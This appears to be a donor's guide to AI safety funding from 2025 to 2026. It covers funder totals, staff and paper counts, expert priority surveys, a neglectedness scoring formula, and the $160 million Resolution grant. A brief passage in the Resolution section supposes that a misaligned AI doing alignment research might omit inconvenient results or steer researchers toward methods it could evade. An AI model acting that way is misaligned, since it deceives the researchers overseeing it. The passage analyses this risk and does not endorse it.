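Some money appears twice. In 2025 Coefficient Giving granted $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund's platform. Manifund thinks such overlaps are too small to change the overall picture.

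Differences over what counts as AI safety matter more. Manifund's $409 million for Coefficient Giving includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million would reduce its share of the 2025 total to 69 percent. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) draws on the websites of the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended, and concludes that 86 percent of the money went to AI. That would be about $30 million of the fund's $34 million, so the table's figure for the fund is a little too high.

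The OpenAI Foundation's row is the least certain. The foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. By November it had not published a list of the grants, and some of the money will go to problems other than catastrophes from AI. Without that row, the 2026 total drops to $1.6 billion and Coefficient Giving's share rises to 62 percent.

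The other 2026 figures could also be well off, in either direction. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main round, but recommended more than twice that. An earlier version of Manifund's guide estimated $354 million for Longview by doubling the growth in Longview's reported total over the first half of the year. The November version uses $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down.

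### What the grants pay for

A breakdown by type of work would help a donor more than the totals, but Coefficient Giving's public database doesn't allow a reliable one. In the older list, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a leadership training programme, a project on export controls for AI chips and improvements to a mathematics benchmark all have the same label.

The database is also incomplete. Its two relevant funds show $287 million in grants for 2026 so far, according to Manifund, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in August alone. Three of the largest or best-known grants are missing: $160 million for Resolution (Geoffrey Irving's new alignment organisation), the $70 million for Redwood, and $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute.

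The best official figures are for technical research. Coefficient Giving reports that its technical safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If these figures are counted the same way as its overall totals, technical research rose from 27 to 45 percent of the total, and security and fieldbuilding received most of the remaining $194 million in 2025. The team says it expanded because more capable models had made experiments easier, so progress now depended mainly on money and talent.

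*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), an outsider's work of a few hours, sorted the foundation's grants mostly by their names. It found $28 million in technical grants for 2024, with 68 percent going to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. Other technical grants had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million. The author worried that the foundation was paying to learn when frightening systems would arrive but doing little to prevent them.

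The foundation's later total for 2024 is $18 million higher than the one in the analysis. Even if all of that $18 million went to work other than evaluations, that work would have received about $27 million, less than half of the 2022 amount. So funding for it probably did fall, but by less than it first appeared.

A grantmaker at the foundation said in a comment on *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* that many of the year's grants came from a single call for work on evaluations. Another commenter pointed out that the foundation filed much of its technical training under a different programme. A tally of one year's grants under one programme can therefore make a single call look like a lasting priority, or a funded subject look unfunded.

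The number of grants is also a poor guide. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200. The single grant to Resolution is more than 17 times that total.

Manifund has since built a broader database, called Trace. *Announcing Trace* reports that it held more than 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion at launch. By November it held over 4,900, worth $3.5 billion. The increase may reflect better records as much as new giving, because Manifund keeps adding old grants. Manifund (2026) warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels and that some totals are guesses. Trace can itemise only 9 percent of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated $47 million. The database is useful for looking up who funds an organisation, but it is not yet a reliable source for how much each subject receives.

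### Governments and companies

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy in about 2023. It lists $309 million in government funding: $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, $74 million for the British research agency ARIA, and smaller sums from Canada, the United States and Australia.

That conclusion conflicts with Coefficient Giving's own figures. The history counts only itemised grants, which total $335 million from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, but Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025. Governments probably look dominant in the history because they announced a few large programmes, while much of the philanthropic money never appeared as separate grants.

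Some programmes also combine public and private money. Open Philanthropy provided about $5 million of a $20 million safety programme at the US National Science Foundation. Britain's Alignment Project is a research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, but it does not publish how much each contributed. Adding up the totals that every backer claims to support would count the same money several times.

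The biggest unknown is what AI companies spend on their own safety research. An estimate from a few years ago put it at $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million) for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture. The method was to multiply a guess at the size of each safety team, such as 10 to 40 researchers at Anthropic, by typical salaries, then double the result to cover other costs. The companies have grown enormously since then, and doubling salaries can't capture what large experiments on their best models cost.

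A company's promise of resources for safety doesn't show how much it delivered. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on aligning superintelligence, but disbanded the team less than a year later. Outsiders have no figure for Anthropic either, since it dropped METR's planned check.

The companies' safety spending could exceed everything in the table. If 1 percent of the $600 billion they now invest in AI each year went to safety, that would be $6 billion, more than three times what the listed funders expect to give in 2026.

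Recorded funding for outsiders is much smaller. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million that leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023. The fund now appears to be winding down. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. At $50 million a year, this would place NVIDIA among the larger funders in the table, although the researchers can't use computing power to pay salaries.

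### People

About 1,100 people worked at AI safety organisations in 2025, counting part-time staff as fractions. About 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. The researcher who made this count had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022.

For the newer count, he used web searches and an AI research tool to list 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones. He then visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on safety. In the trend he fitted, technical staff grew by 21 percent a year, which would put the 2022 figure nearer 340 than 300. With either figure, non-technical staff grew faster.

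The list overcounts some groups and undercounts others. It includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. It lists 25 people at a Cambridge centre, though a member of the centre thinks only about a quarter of its work concerns the most advanced AI. It lists only 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where a staff member counted 18. It includes policy staff at OpenAI and DeepMind but none at Anthropic.

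The count's most important omissions are people who work on safety outside organisations known for it. It leaves out a professor who spends half her time on ways to attack language models and half on making them faster, as well as most researchers at Chinese institutes. Trainees are also easy to miss. The count includes 20 people at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, but MATS takes about 100 scholars in each of several cohorts a year and says more than 80 percent of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. So the true total is probably well above 1,100, but nobody knows by how much.

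The British government's AI Security Institute has 50 technical and 25 policy staff in the count, more than any company or charity. The European Union's AI Office has 50 staff. Anthropic has 40 technical staff, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. These figures are guesses from public information, and they were probably too low even in 2025.

There is no comparable count for 2026. If technical staff kept growing at 21 percent while the listed funders more than tripled their giving, money per person would rise about 2.7 times. Some of the extra money will pay for computing and higher salaries, both of which Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to budget for. Some will pay for people organisations have yet to hire, so staff counts tend to lag behind funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, for example, announces a plan to grow from 15 researchers to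 more than 30 within a year.

### Papers

In July 2026, researchers with a small grant from BlueDot published a classification of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. They used a language model to classify each paper as about AI safety or not, based on its title and abstract, and then to assign each of the 2,328 safety papers to one of 17 subjects.

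| Conference year | Share about AI safety | Number about AI safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share nearly tripled in 2024, the first full year of papers that researchers could have started after ChatGPT came out. Companies had begun selling chatbots whose faults academics could study.

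Interpretability is the largest subject, with 657 papers, followed by training models to behave as intended, with 457. Another 584 papers are about attacks on AI systems, covering either ways to make the systems misbehave or ways to make them harder to fool. The smallest subjects include the welfare of AI systems (2 papers), biological risk (3) and AI control (9), which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

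The growth to 8.3 percent covers all safety papers, not only those about preventing a catastrophe. Only 106 of the 2,328 safety papers fall under dangerous capabilities, scheming, control, biological risk or "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Some interpretability research is at least as relevant to catastrophe, but a paper on how a small network recognises images may have little to do with it. The researchers didn't try to score relevance to existential risk, because they found language models bad at judging it.

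The dedicated safety field produces a shrinking share of these papers. The researchers searched the full texts for connections to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found one in 5 of 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers they could retrieve from 2026, or 16 percent. They think the search missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which would hardly change the result. The dedicated field published 30 times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, but everyone else's output grew from 4 papers to about 800.

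Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, far more than any other philanthropic funder but only about 5 percent of those whose full text was available. If academics already write hundreds of papers a year about attacks on language models without philanthropic money, a grant for one more probably adds little. But acknowledgements don't show indirect effects. For example, a professor may have moved into the subject because a student came back from a training programme that donors had paid for.

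Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107, since company researchers often advise people elsewhere or write papers with them. These numbers are a poor measure of what the companies know or even publish. Anthropic puts much of its interpretability research on its own website, and a count of conference papers leaves out any research that a company keeps private.

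### Which subjects are neglected

The records strongly support the claim that far less money goes to safety than to capabilities. The funders in the table expect to give about $1 to safety for every $320 invested in AI. Adding a hypothetical $6 billion from the companies would raise safety funding to only 1.3 percent of that investment. The funders' expected total for 2026 is less than a fiftieth of the $100 billion that Jones considers easy to justify.

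Not every kind of project is short of money, but a small project can easily go without funding while the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, looks for more ways to give. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. A much smaller programme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications in 2026 for a total of $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 received money.

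Claims about particular subjects are harder to check, because the measures disagree:

| Subject | Staff at listed organisations, 2025 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | An example of its funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 657 | $2.6M to EleutherAI in 2023 |
| Evaluations | 100 | 55 | About $19M from Open Philanthropy in 2024 |
| AI control | 11 | 9 | More than $70M to Redwood over two years |

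The staff figure for each subject adds up the staff of the organisations that the 2025 count assigned to it. These figures are crude because the count assigned each organisation to only one subject. For example, all of Anthropic's 40 researchers count under interpretability, though many of them surely work on other things.

Counts of papers and people make AI control look almost abandoned, but one organisation that helped start the subject has just received one of the largest grants in the field's history. Some control research may also be among the 53 papers on monitoring. Grant totals, in turn, may make interpretability look less well funded than it is. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds only about $1 million in grants for interpretability and concludes that attention has run far ahead of money, but the grant to EleutherAI alone was more than twice that total. The paper's grant totals also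 exclude company salaries, and companies employ many of the people who do this work.

Evaluation has 100 staff and received most of the largest funder's technical grants in one year. Its 55 papers are not a sign of neglect, because evaluators mostly write for companies and governments rather than for conferences.

The case is stronger for agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and decide. It has 27 papers, and the organisations in the 2025 count had only eight people working on it after MIRI turned to policy. Both measures are incomplete, but they agree. Tsimerman's institute may bring in more mathematicians. If it does, the money will have arrived before the people, and the 2025 count will soon be out of date.

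Policy as a whole is not neglected relative to technical research, since nearly half of the people in the 2025 count do non-technical work. The 26 policy papers in the conference data are a poor measure of policy work, because people who write about regulation rarely send their work to machine-learning conferences. In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* (2025), Longview calls US policy advocacy underfunded. That could be true even with 500 people doing non-technical work, since many of them do research or work for governments and can't lobby. But no public database separates advocacy from other policy work well enough to test the claim, and the table omits Anthropic's $20 million for political campaigning.

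These records don't capture Wei Dai's illegible problems. None of the 17 subjects covers power corrupting people, or AI changing human values without anyone intending it. If a conference accepted a paper on either, it would be counted under another subject. A donor who sees an empty category may notice a possible gap, but a problem that few people have recognised doesn't get a category.

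## How to choose among research directions

A gap in the funding records may be an opportunity, or it may be a subject that others have sensibly left alone. To tell which, a donor also needs to know how much a solution would matter and how much progress money can buy. Coefficient Giving devised a rule that combines these questions, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a quantitative version of it. (80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers.)

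### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The rule splits the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

1. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
2. Tractability is the share of the problem that people would solve for each percentage increase in spending.
3. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases spending, which is high when a field has little money.

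Multiplying a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar. Suppose that solving a problem would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, that people spend $20 million a year on it, and that 1 percent more spending would solve 0.1 percent of it. An extra $1 million would raise spending by 5 percent, which would solve 0.5 percent of the problem and lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points.

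The donor has to define the problem the same way when estimating how neglected it is and how much good work on it would do. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow, carefully chosen problems tend to score better than broad ones. For example, a donor could make interpretability look neglected by counting only the few people who use it to catch deception, while crediting them with the benefits of the whole field.

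Neglect is a good sign only if other people have bad reasons for staying away. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* lists several: the problem needs skills that most researchers lack, concerns rare events or the far future, or doesn't seem respectable. The paper also says that a problem is more likely to be tractable if researchers have a benchmark for it and are already improving their scores. That test is sensible, but it favours problems that people already understand well enough to measure.

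### Why the next dollar buys less

People tend to solve the easy problems first, so a dollar achieves less as a field grows. A common assumption is that progress grows with the logarithm of spending. If P is the share of the problem solved and R is spending, then

P = k × ln(R) + a constant,

where k measures how tractable the problem is. The progress from the next dollar is the slope of this curve,

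dP/dR = k/R.

If solving the whole problem is worth I, the next dollar is worth I × k/R, the product of importance (I), tractability (k) and neglectedness (1/R). The next dollar therefore does a tenth as much good in a direction that already receives $100 million as in an equally important and tractable one that receives $10 million.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who helped develop the quantitative rule, explains why many fields might follow this curve. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $100,000 each to solve, ten that cost $1 million each and ten that cost $10 million each, and that the hard problems are worth no more on average than the easy ones. Researchers who start with the easy problems solve ten with the first $1 million, ten more with the next $10 million and the last ten with the next $100 million. Each group costs ten times as much as the one before and does the same amount of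 good.

The result doesn't depend much on how well researchers choose problems. In one of Cotton-Barratt's models, a field has 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, and researchers know so little that they work on all of them at once. As spending rises from 200 to 1,000 units, the value of the next unit falls to about a quarter of what it was, compared with a fifth under the logarithmic rule.

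The rule is less reliable at the beginning and end of a field, or when one discovery matters far more than all the others. That may be true of alignment, if a single method would solve most of it. Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefits of work on a single problem of unknown difficulty should often be roughly logarithmic too. If nobody knows whether a problem will cost $10 million or $10 billion to solve, each doubling of the budget has about the same chance of being the one that solves it.

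In *Part 4* (2015) of the same series, he says that data on drug approvals, industrial costs and past research fit the logarithmic rule. Other evidence suggests that returns decline more slowly. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* examined successful researchers at a leading American institution and found that 10 percent more funding was associated with about 3.3 percent more papers, though their quality fell by about 1 percent. If that relationship held, after a tenfold increase in funding the next dollar would produce 21 percent as many papers as before, compared with 10 percent under the logarithmic rule.

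Donors also make different assumptions about how quickly returns diminish. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy treats the returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. But in 2021 it used a flatter curve for GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on global health. On that curve, after spending increases tenfold, the next dollar does 42 percent as much good as before. Neglectedness matters less in choosing a direction when the curve is flatter.

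In Cotton-Barratt's theory, R is everything people have ever spent on a subject, while 80,000 Hours counts one year's spending. The two stay in proportion if a field grows at a steady rate. But if people funded a subject for years and then dropped it, annual spending will make it look more neglected than it is. Agent foundations, which MIRI worked on before it turned to policy, may be an example.

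The field's main funders expect to give about 200 times as much in 2026 as one estimate of worldwide spending in 2017. By the logarithmic rule, an extra dollar should now buy about 1/200 as much progress as it did then. The comparison is rough because the two totals cover somewhat different things. The problem may also have become more tractable, since researchers can now experiment on capable models that didn't exist in 2017. Still, 2017 arguments for giving to AI safety are worth rechecking, because a drop this large could overturn them.

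### Two corrections

The rule assumes that the project wouldn't happen without the donor. The attack on Hugging Face probably made this less true, because companies now have stronger commercial reasons to pay for safety and security. One argument made in September 2026 is that donors should therefore be wary of work that an AI company might well produce itself within a couple of months. An example is better defences against users who try to hijack an AI agent, since customers want them. The objection applies much less to methods for verifying a treaty or for aligning systems far more capable than today's.

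A company's version of the work isn't always a good substitute, though. A team under pressure to improve a score may train away the visible signs of a problem and leave the underlying problem harder to detect. So the donor should ask how much useful work would happen anyway, which may be less than the amount of similar-looking work.

The rule also leaves out harm. A project may make models more capable, bring in customers or free a company's own money for capabilities.

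With both corrections, the value of the next million dollars is

score = V(1 − s)/R − c.

Here V is importance times tractability, R is current spending in millions of dollars, s is the share of the work that others would do anyway, and c is the harm done by each extra million.

### A worked comparison

Suppose that direction A makes today's safeguards more dependable. It is important and tractable (V = 10), but it already receives $100 million, companies would do 70 percent of the new work themselves, and each million does 0.04 units of harm. Its score is

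10 × 0.3/100 − 0.04 = −0.01.

Direction B looks for ways to check the alignment of systems that people can't easily supervise. It is less tractable, so V is only 4, but it receives $10 million, others would do 10 percent of the new work, and each million does 0.01 units of harm. Its score is

4 × 0.9/10 − 0.01 = 0.35.

All these values are invented, so it is worth checking how much the scores depend on them:

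| Change to the guesses | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.01 | 0.35 |
| Ignore harm and what others would do | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Others would do only 20% of A | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| A does as little harm as B | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| B already receives $100 million | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| B is a tenth as tractable | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Others would do only 20% of A, and B already receives $100 million | 0.04 | 0.03 |

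No reasonable change to A alone puts it ahead of B. Its V would have to be about 130 instead of 10. But B's lead depends heavily on the claim that it receives only $10 million, which could easily be wrong because companies keep much of their research private. If B receives $100 million, one more change is enough to reverse the ranking.

The shape of the curve matters as much. Before the corrections, A is worth two and a half times as much as B at equal funding. Under the logarithmic rule, B's smaller budget makes its next dollar ten times as valuable as it would be with A's budget, so B comes out well ahead. On the curve Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell, the smaller budget makes that dollar only 2.4 times as valuable, so the two directions are almost equal.

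A's negative score does not show that A does harm, because the score is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. It becomes positive if c is below 0.03. It also becomes positive if companies would have done 70 percent of the harm anyway, as well as 70 percent of the good. In that case V/R and c shrink by the same proportion, and A scores 0.018. The formula counts the harm in full because a donor's project can do damage that a company's own work would not. For example, a non-profit usually publishes its methods for every developer to use, while a company may keep them to itself.

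B's score of 0.35 applies only to the next million dollars. If B received another $90 million, the last million would be worth about 0.03 and the average million about 0.08. A donor who used the score to justify the whole $90 million would overstate its value more than fourfold.

### How experts rank directions

Researchers are the obvious people to ask for these guesses. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) did so in *Expert Survey*, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written relevant papers, to rate 105 areas of technical research. Only 53 took part, about half of them academics. They were asked to rate only areas they knew well, and each area received about five ratings on average.

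Participants rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The statement on importance was that solving the area's main challenges would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of economic damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings for each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise score". They left out 29 areas with too few ratings.

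| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 to 4 |
| Testing models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
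| Finding abilities that a model hides or that nobody has tested | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 8 |
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |

The first five are among the six highest-scoring areas. Most of the areas near the top involve testing or monitoring AI systems, while research on the mathematics of machine learning scored near the bottom. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions.

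The exact order means very little. If one of the three people who rated the importance of forecasting had given it a 4 instead of a 5, forecasting would have dropped from first place to third. O'Brien and colleagues meant their list of the 15 most promising areas to include only those that averaged at least 4 on both importance and tractability, but two of the 15 fall short on tractability. Since the survey was anonymous, they also couldn't check whether people favoured their own subjects.

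For a donor, a bigger problem is that the survey didn't ask how much money each area already receives. The promise score is a rough stand-in for V, not for the value of the next dollar. The top area scores only 1.25 times as high as the fifteenth, while funding can easily differ tenfold. Evaluations do well in the survey, but they also received most of Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2024. A donor who divided the scores by current spending might get a very different list.

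Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, do take existing work into account. At their workshop, 14 experts rated the importance of 68 possible projects for making AI systems more secure. Seven other experts rated the effort each project would take, and researchers counted the organisations or programmes already working on it. The cost-effectiveness of a project is then

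average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The 1 stands for the new project, so the formula divides the credit equally between it and the existing ones. It also keeps the score finite when nobody is working on a problem. (80,000 Hours deals with this by assuming that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.)

The ranking by cost-effectiveness is very different from the ranking by importance, and only two projects are in the top ten of both. The most important project, a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI, scored 46.89 for importance but only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective project, an online collection of security guides and training materials, scored 2.29 for cost-effectiveness but only 8.75 for importance. The strategy's importance score is about five times as high,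 but its penalty for effort and existing work is nearly 70 times as large.

Those figures are rough as well. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 points, to match the wording of the scoring rubric. If one of 14 people changes a 4 to a 5, a project's average therefore rises by more than six points, nearly as much as the guides scored in total. A large government programme and a small start-up also count equally as existing efforts. Several authors work for companies that sell services the paper recommends, such as security tests and tools for overseeing AI agents. They disclosed this, and the paper went to independent reviewers.

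The two surveys agree about some expensive security work, such as confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs. It was among the most important projects in both, but it had low tractability in O'Brien's survey and a cost-effectiveness of only 0.02 in Gekker's. If a secure chip costs $200 million to develop, the first $10 million may produce nothing that anyone can use, so the logarithmic rule doesn't hold. A government or a very large donor could therefore be right to fund the whole project, even if a small donor would be right not to contribute.

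A different group may not want more technical research at all. In February 2026, attendees at a meeting of leaders in existential-risk work chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and corporate advocacy ranked near the top, while technical AI safety ranked tenth of 14, chosen by 15 percent. One critic estimated that the circles invited by the organisers represent perhaps 30 percent of the thinking on the subject. The result is useful mainly as a warning that a panel's priorities depend on who is on it.

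Singapore AISI's priorities come from a broader group of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, who agreed on the list by consensus and gave no scores. This year they added society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse as a fourth main area, alongside assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. They say existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. For child sexual abuse material, for example, they think the science is fairly mature and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. More research money would do little to speed up that adoption.

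Rankings also go out of date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey that closed on 15 July 2026, right before the attack on Hugging Face, and warns that a lot has happened since. O'Brien's survey closed more than a year earlier. Its participants may have been right that $10 million would help with monitoring AI agents, but companies have much more reason to pay for that now.

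### The hardest version of the problem

Some researchers prefer to start from the worst plausible case. They ask what people would need if alignment turned out to be very hard, and work on that even if progress is slow.

Donors can apply additionality to the outcome instead of the budget by asking whether their money would change what happens. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the companies' ordinary methods will be good enough. If they are, a donor who improves them a little doesn't change whether humanity survives. Nearly all of the donor's influence is in the other 30 percent of cases, so the money should go to work that would help in those cases.

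Surveys like O'Brien's put such work at a disadvantage, because they ask what $10 million could achieve in two years. One example is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows. If people could do this, they might be able to supervise a model even when they couldn't check its work themselves. Participants rated this research more important than two of the areas in the top 15, but they doubted that a small grant would achieve much.

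The argument is weaker if ordinary methods might almost work, because a modest improvement could then decide the outcome. Alignment might instead be so hard that nobody could solve it in time, and research on that case would be wasted too. Researchers who work on systems that don't exist yet get little feedback, so they may spend years on a difficulty that never arises. The rule makes most sense for problems that are too hard for companies to solve by default but that researchers could still solve in time.

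### Hidden problems

Wei Dai would look for problems that company leaders are likely to overlook and make those problems visible. The scoring formula works badly for such problems. When almost nobody has noticed a problem, R is close to zero, so the score is enormous even if V is little more than a guess.

Still, the formula shows why Dai's approach could be cheap. Before leaders recognise a problem, almost no one but a donor would pay to study it. Once leaders recognise it, companies and governments may pay for the solution. A $1 million grant for research that explains a problem well could therefore lead others to spend $100 million on it.

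It is hard to know which obscure problems are real, because some are obscure only because people looked at them and found nothing. A donor can ask for evidence that a sceptic would accept, such as an experiment in which a current model shows the problem on a small scale. But some problems on Dai's list, such as whether AI will corrupt the people who control it, are hard to test by experiment, and a donor who insists on experiments will miss them.

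### Spreading bets

A donor who isn't sure which rule to follow may want to fund some of everything. The logarithmic rule partly supports this, even for a donor who doesn't mind risk, because the best direction's score falls as it gets more money, until another direction is just as good.

In the worked example, A and B together receive $110 million. To do the most good with that total, people should move money from A to B until the next dollar is worth the same in both:

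3/R − 0.04 = 3.6/(110 − R) − 0.01,

where R is now the spending on A. The solution is about $38 million for A and $72 million for B. So A should keep more than a third of its current budget, even though its score is negative today. It has too much money, but it would still be worth funding if it had less.

The best split for the whole field is a poor guide for a single small donor. Someone with $1 million should give all of it to B, because B will still score far higher afterwards. Coefficient Giving is large enough to change R for almost any direction it funds, so it has to spread its money.

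Dividing money among many small grants has mixed effects. With total funding held constant, *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* found that researchers with more grants wrote more papers, but of lower average quality. That could be bad for AI safety, where one important result may matter more than many minor ones. Funding several projects also gives little protection against failure if they all rely on the same assumption. For example, ten projects that need a model to write out its reasoning honestly will all fail if models stop doing so.

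### Automating the research

By contrast, Coefficient Giving made the largest recent bet on a single direction in August 2026, when it granted $160 million to Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new alignment organisation, to use AI to speed up alignment research. That is about a sixth of what the foundation expects to commit in the whole year.

Resolution, formerly Sequent, will receive a base grant of $108 million, plus $52 million if its hiring succeeds and it needs the computing power. It will give a small part of the base to other researchers. Coefficient Giving, its sole funder so far, confirmed the grant only six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution plans to pay much more than universities and non-profits usually do, but it won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff.

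The first argument for the grant is that it could speed up theoretical work on alignment. Most of that work takes place at universities and small non-profits, while AI companies have large teams, enormous computing power and quick feedback from experiments. Resolution wants to give theoretical work the same advantages. It says the best AI systems can now make real progress on theory, so a small group of excellent researchers could direct a much larger amount of work done by AI.

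Resolution chose theory partly because the results are easier to check. If an AI system raises a model's score on a safety test, people still have to find out whether the system made the model safer or just exploited a weakness in the test. With a mathematical proof, a computer can often check whether it is valid. Resolution also plans experiments, but no large training runs. It would count evidence that alignment is very hard as a success, since such evidence could persuade people to slow down.

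Resolution fits several of the rules above. It aims at a version of alignment that companies can't easily sell, so much of the work might not happen otherwise. It also avoids large training runs, which limits the most direct way it could advance capabilities.

One objection is that a valid proof can still be about the wrong thing. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real neural network or that the conclusion is what people mean by safety. Researchers still have to make those judgments, and this may limit progress as machines produce theorems faster than people can think about what they mean. Resolution's experiments could catch some mistakes in those judgments.

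People may also be unable to trust the AI systems that do the work. A misaligned system might leave out an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards methods that it could evade. Singapore AISI notes that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that people may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight. Proof-checking gives Resolution some protection, but it doesn't cover the choice of research questions. The danger is greatest with the most capable systems, which would also help the most.

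Critics of automating research doubt that it favours safety. If AI can do alignment research, it can probably do capabilities research too, and the companies have far more computing power to put into that. People at the February meeting disagreed about whether automated alignment research is a plan or is hard to distinguish from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. Resolution would answer that companies will automate their own research whatever Resolution does, so safety will fall further behind if nobody automates alignment. That argument is convincing as long as Resolution mainly uses existing tools. It would be less convincing if Resolution developed and published better ways to organise AI researchers, because companies could use those to build stronger models.

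The size of the grant is a problem under the logarithmic rule. Suppose someone spent $160 million in one year on a direction like B, which starts with $10 million. The total gain after subtracting harm would be

3.6 × ln(170/10) − 160 × 0.01 = 8.6,

or about 0.05 per million, less than a sixth of the value of the first million. If AI made each new dollar do the work of ten, the total would rise to 16.7. That is nearly double, but not ten times as much, because the extra effort would go into harder and harder problems. The grant could still be an excellent one. A gain of 0.05 per million is better than A offers, and automation may open up problems that were out of reach at any price.

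The gain from funding Resolution also depends on whom it hires. If it recruits researchers who would otherwise have built stronger models, the gain is larger than the formula estimates. If it mostly recruits from universities and other safety organisations, the field loses the work those researchers would have done there, and the donor should count only how much more valuable their work at Resolution is. Making $52 million depend partly on hiring helps only if Coefficient Giving looks at where the new staff came from as well as how many there are.

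## When to spend and who should decide

Coefficient Giving confirmed its $160 million grant to Resolution after six weeks. It could have invested the money and decided in a few years whether automated alignment research was worth funding. A donor who moves that fast has to believe that money does more good now than later and trust the judgment of a few people.

### Early work and late work

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), when he expected the work to take decades. One of them, which he called nearsightedness, favours waiting. People see distant problems poorly, so someone who starts long before a danger arrives may prepare for the wrong version of it.

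Ord's other considerations favour starting some kinds of work early. A field's direction is easier to change while the field is small. People who improve their skills or methods early benefit for longer, and early recruits can bring in more recruits. Some research also has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before, so hiring more people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord concluded that people should put more effort into steering the field, improving themselves and growing the field over the next decade, which ended in 2024, and more into research on specific dangers after that.

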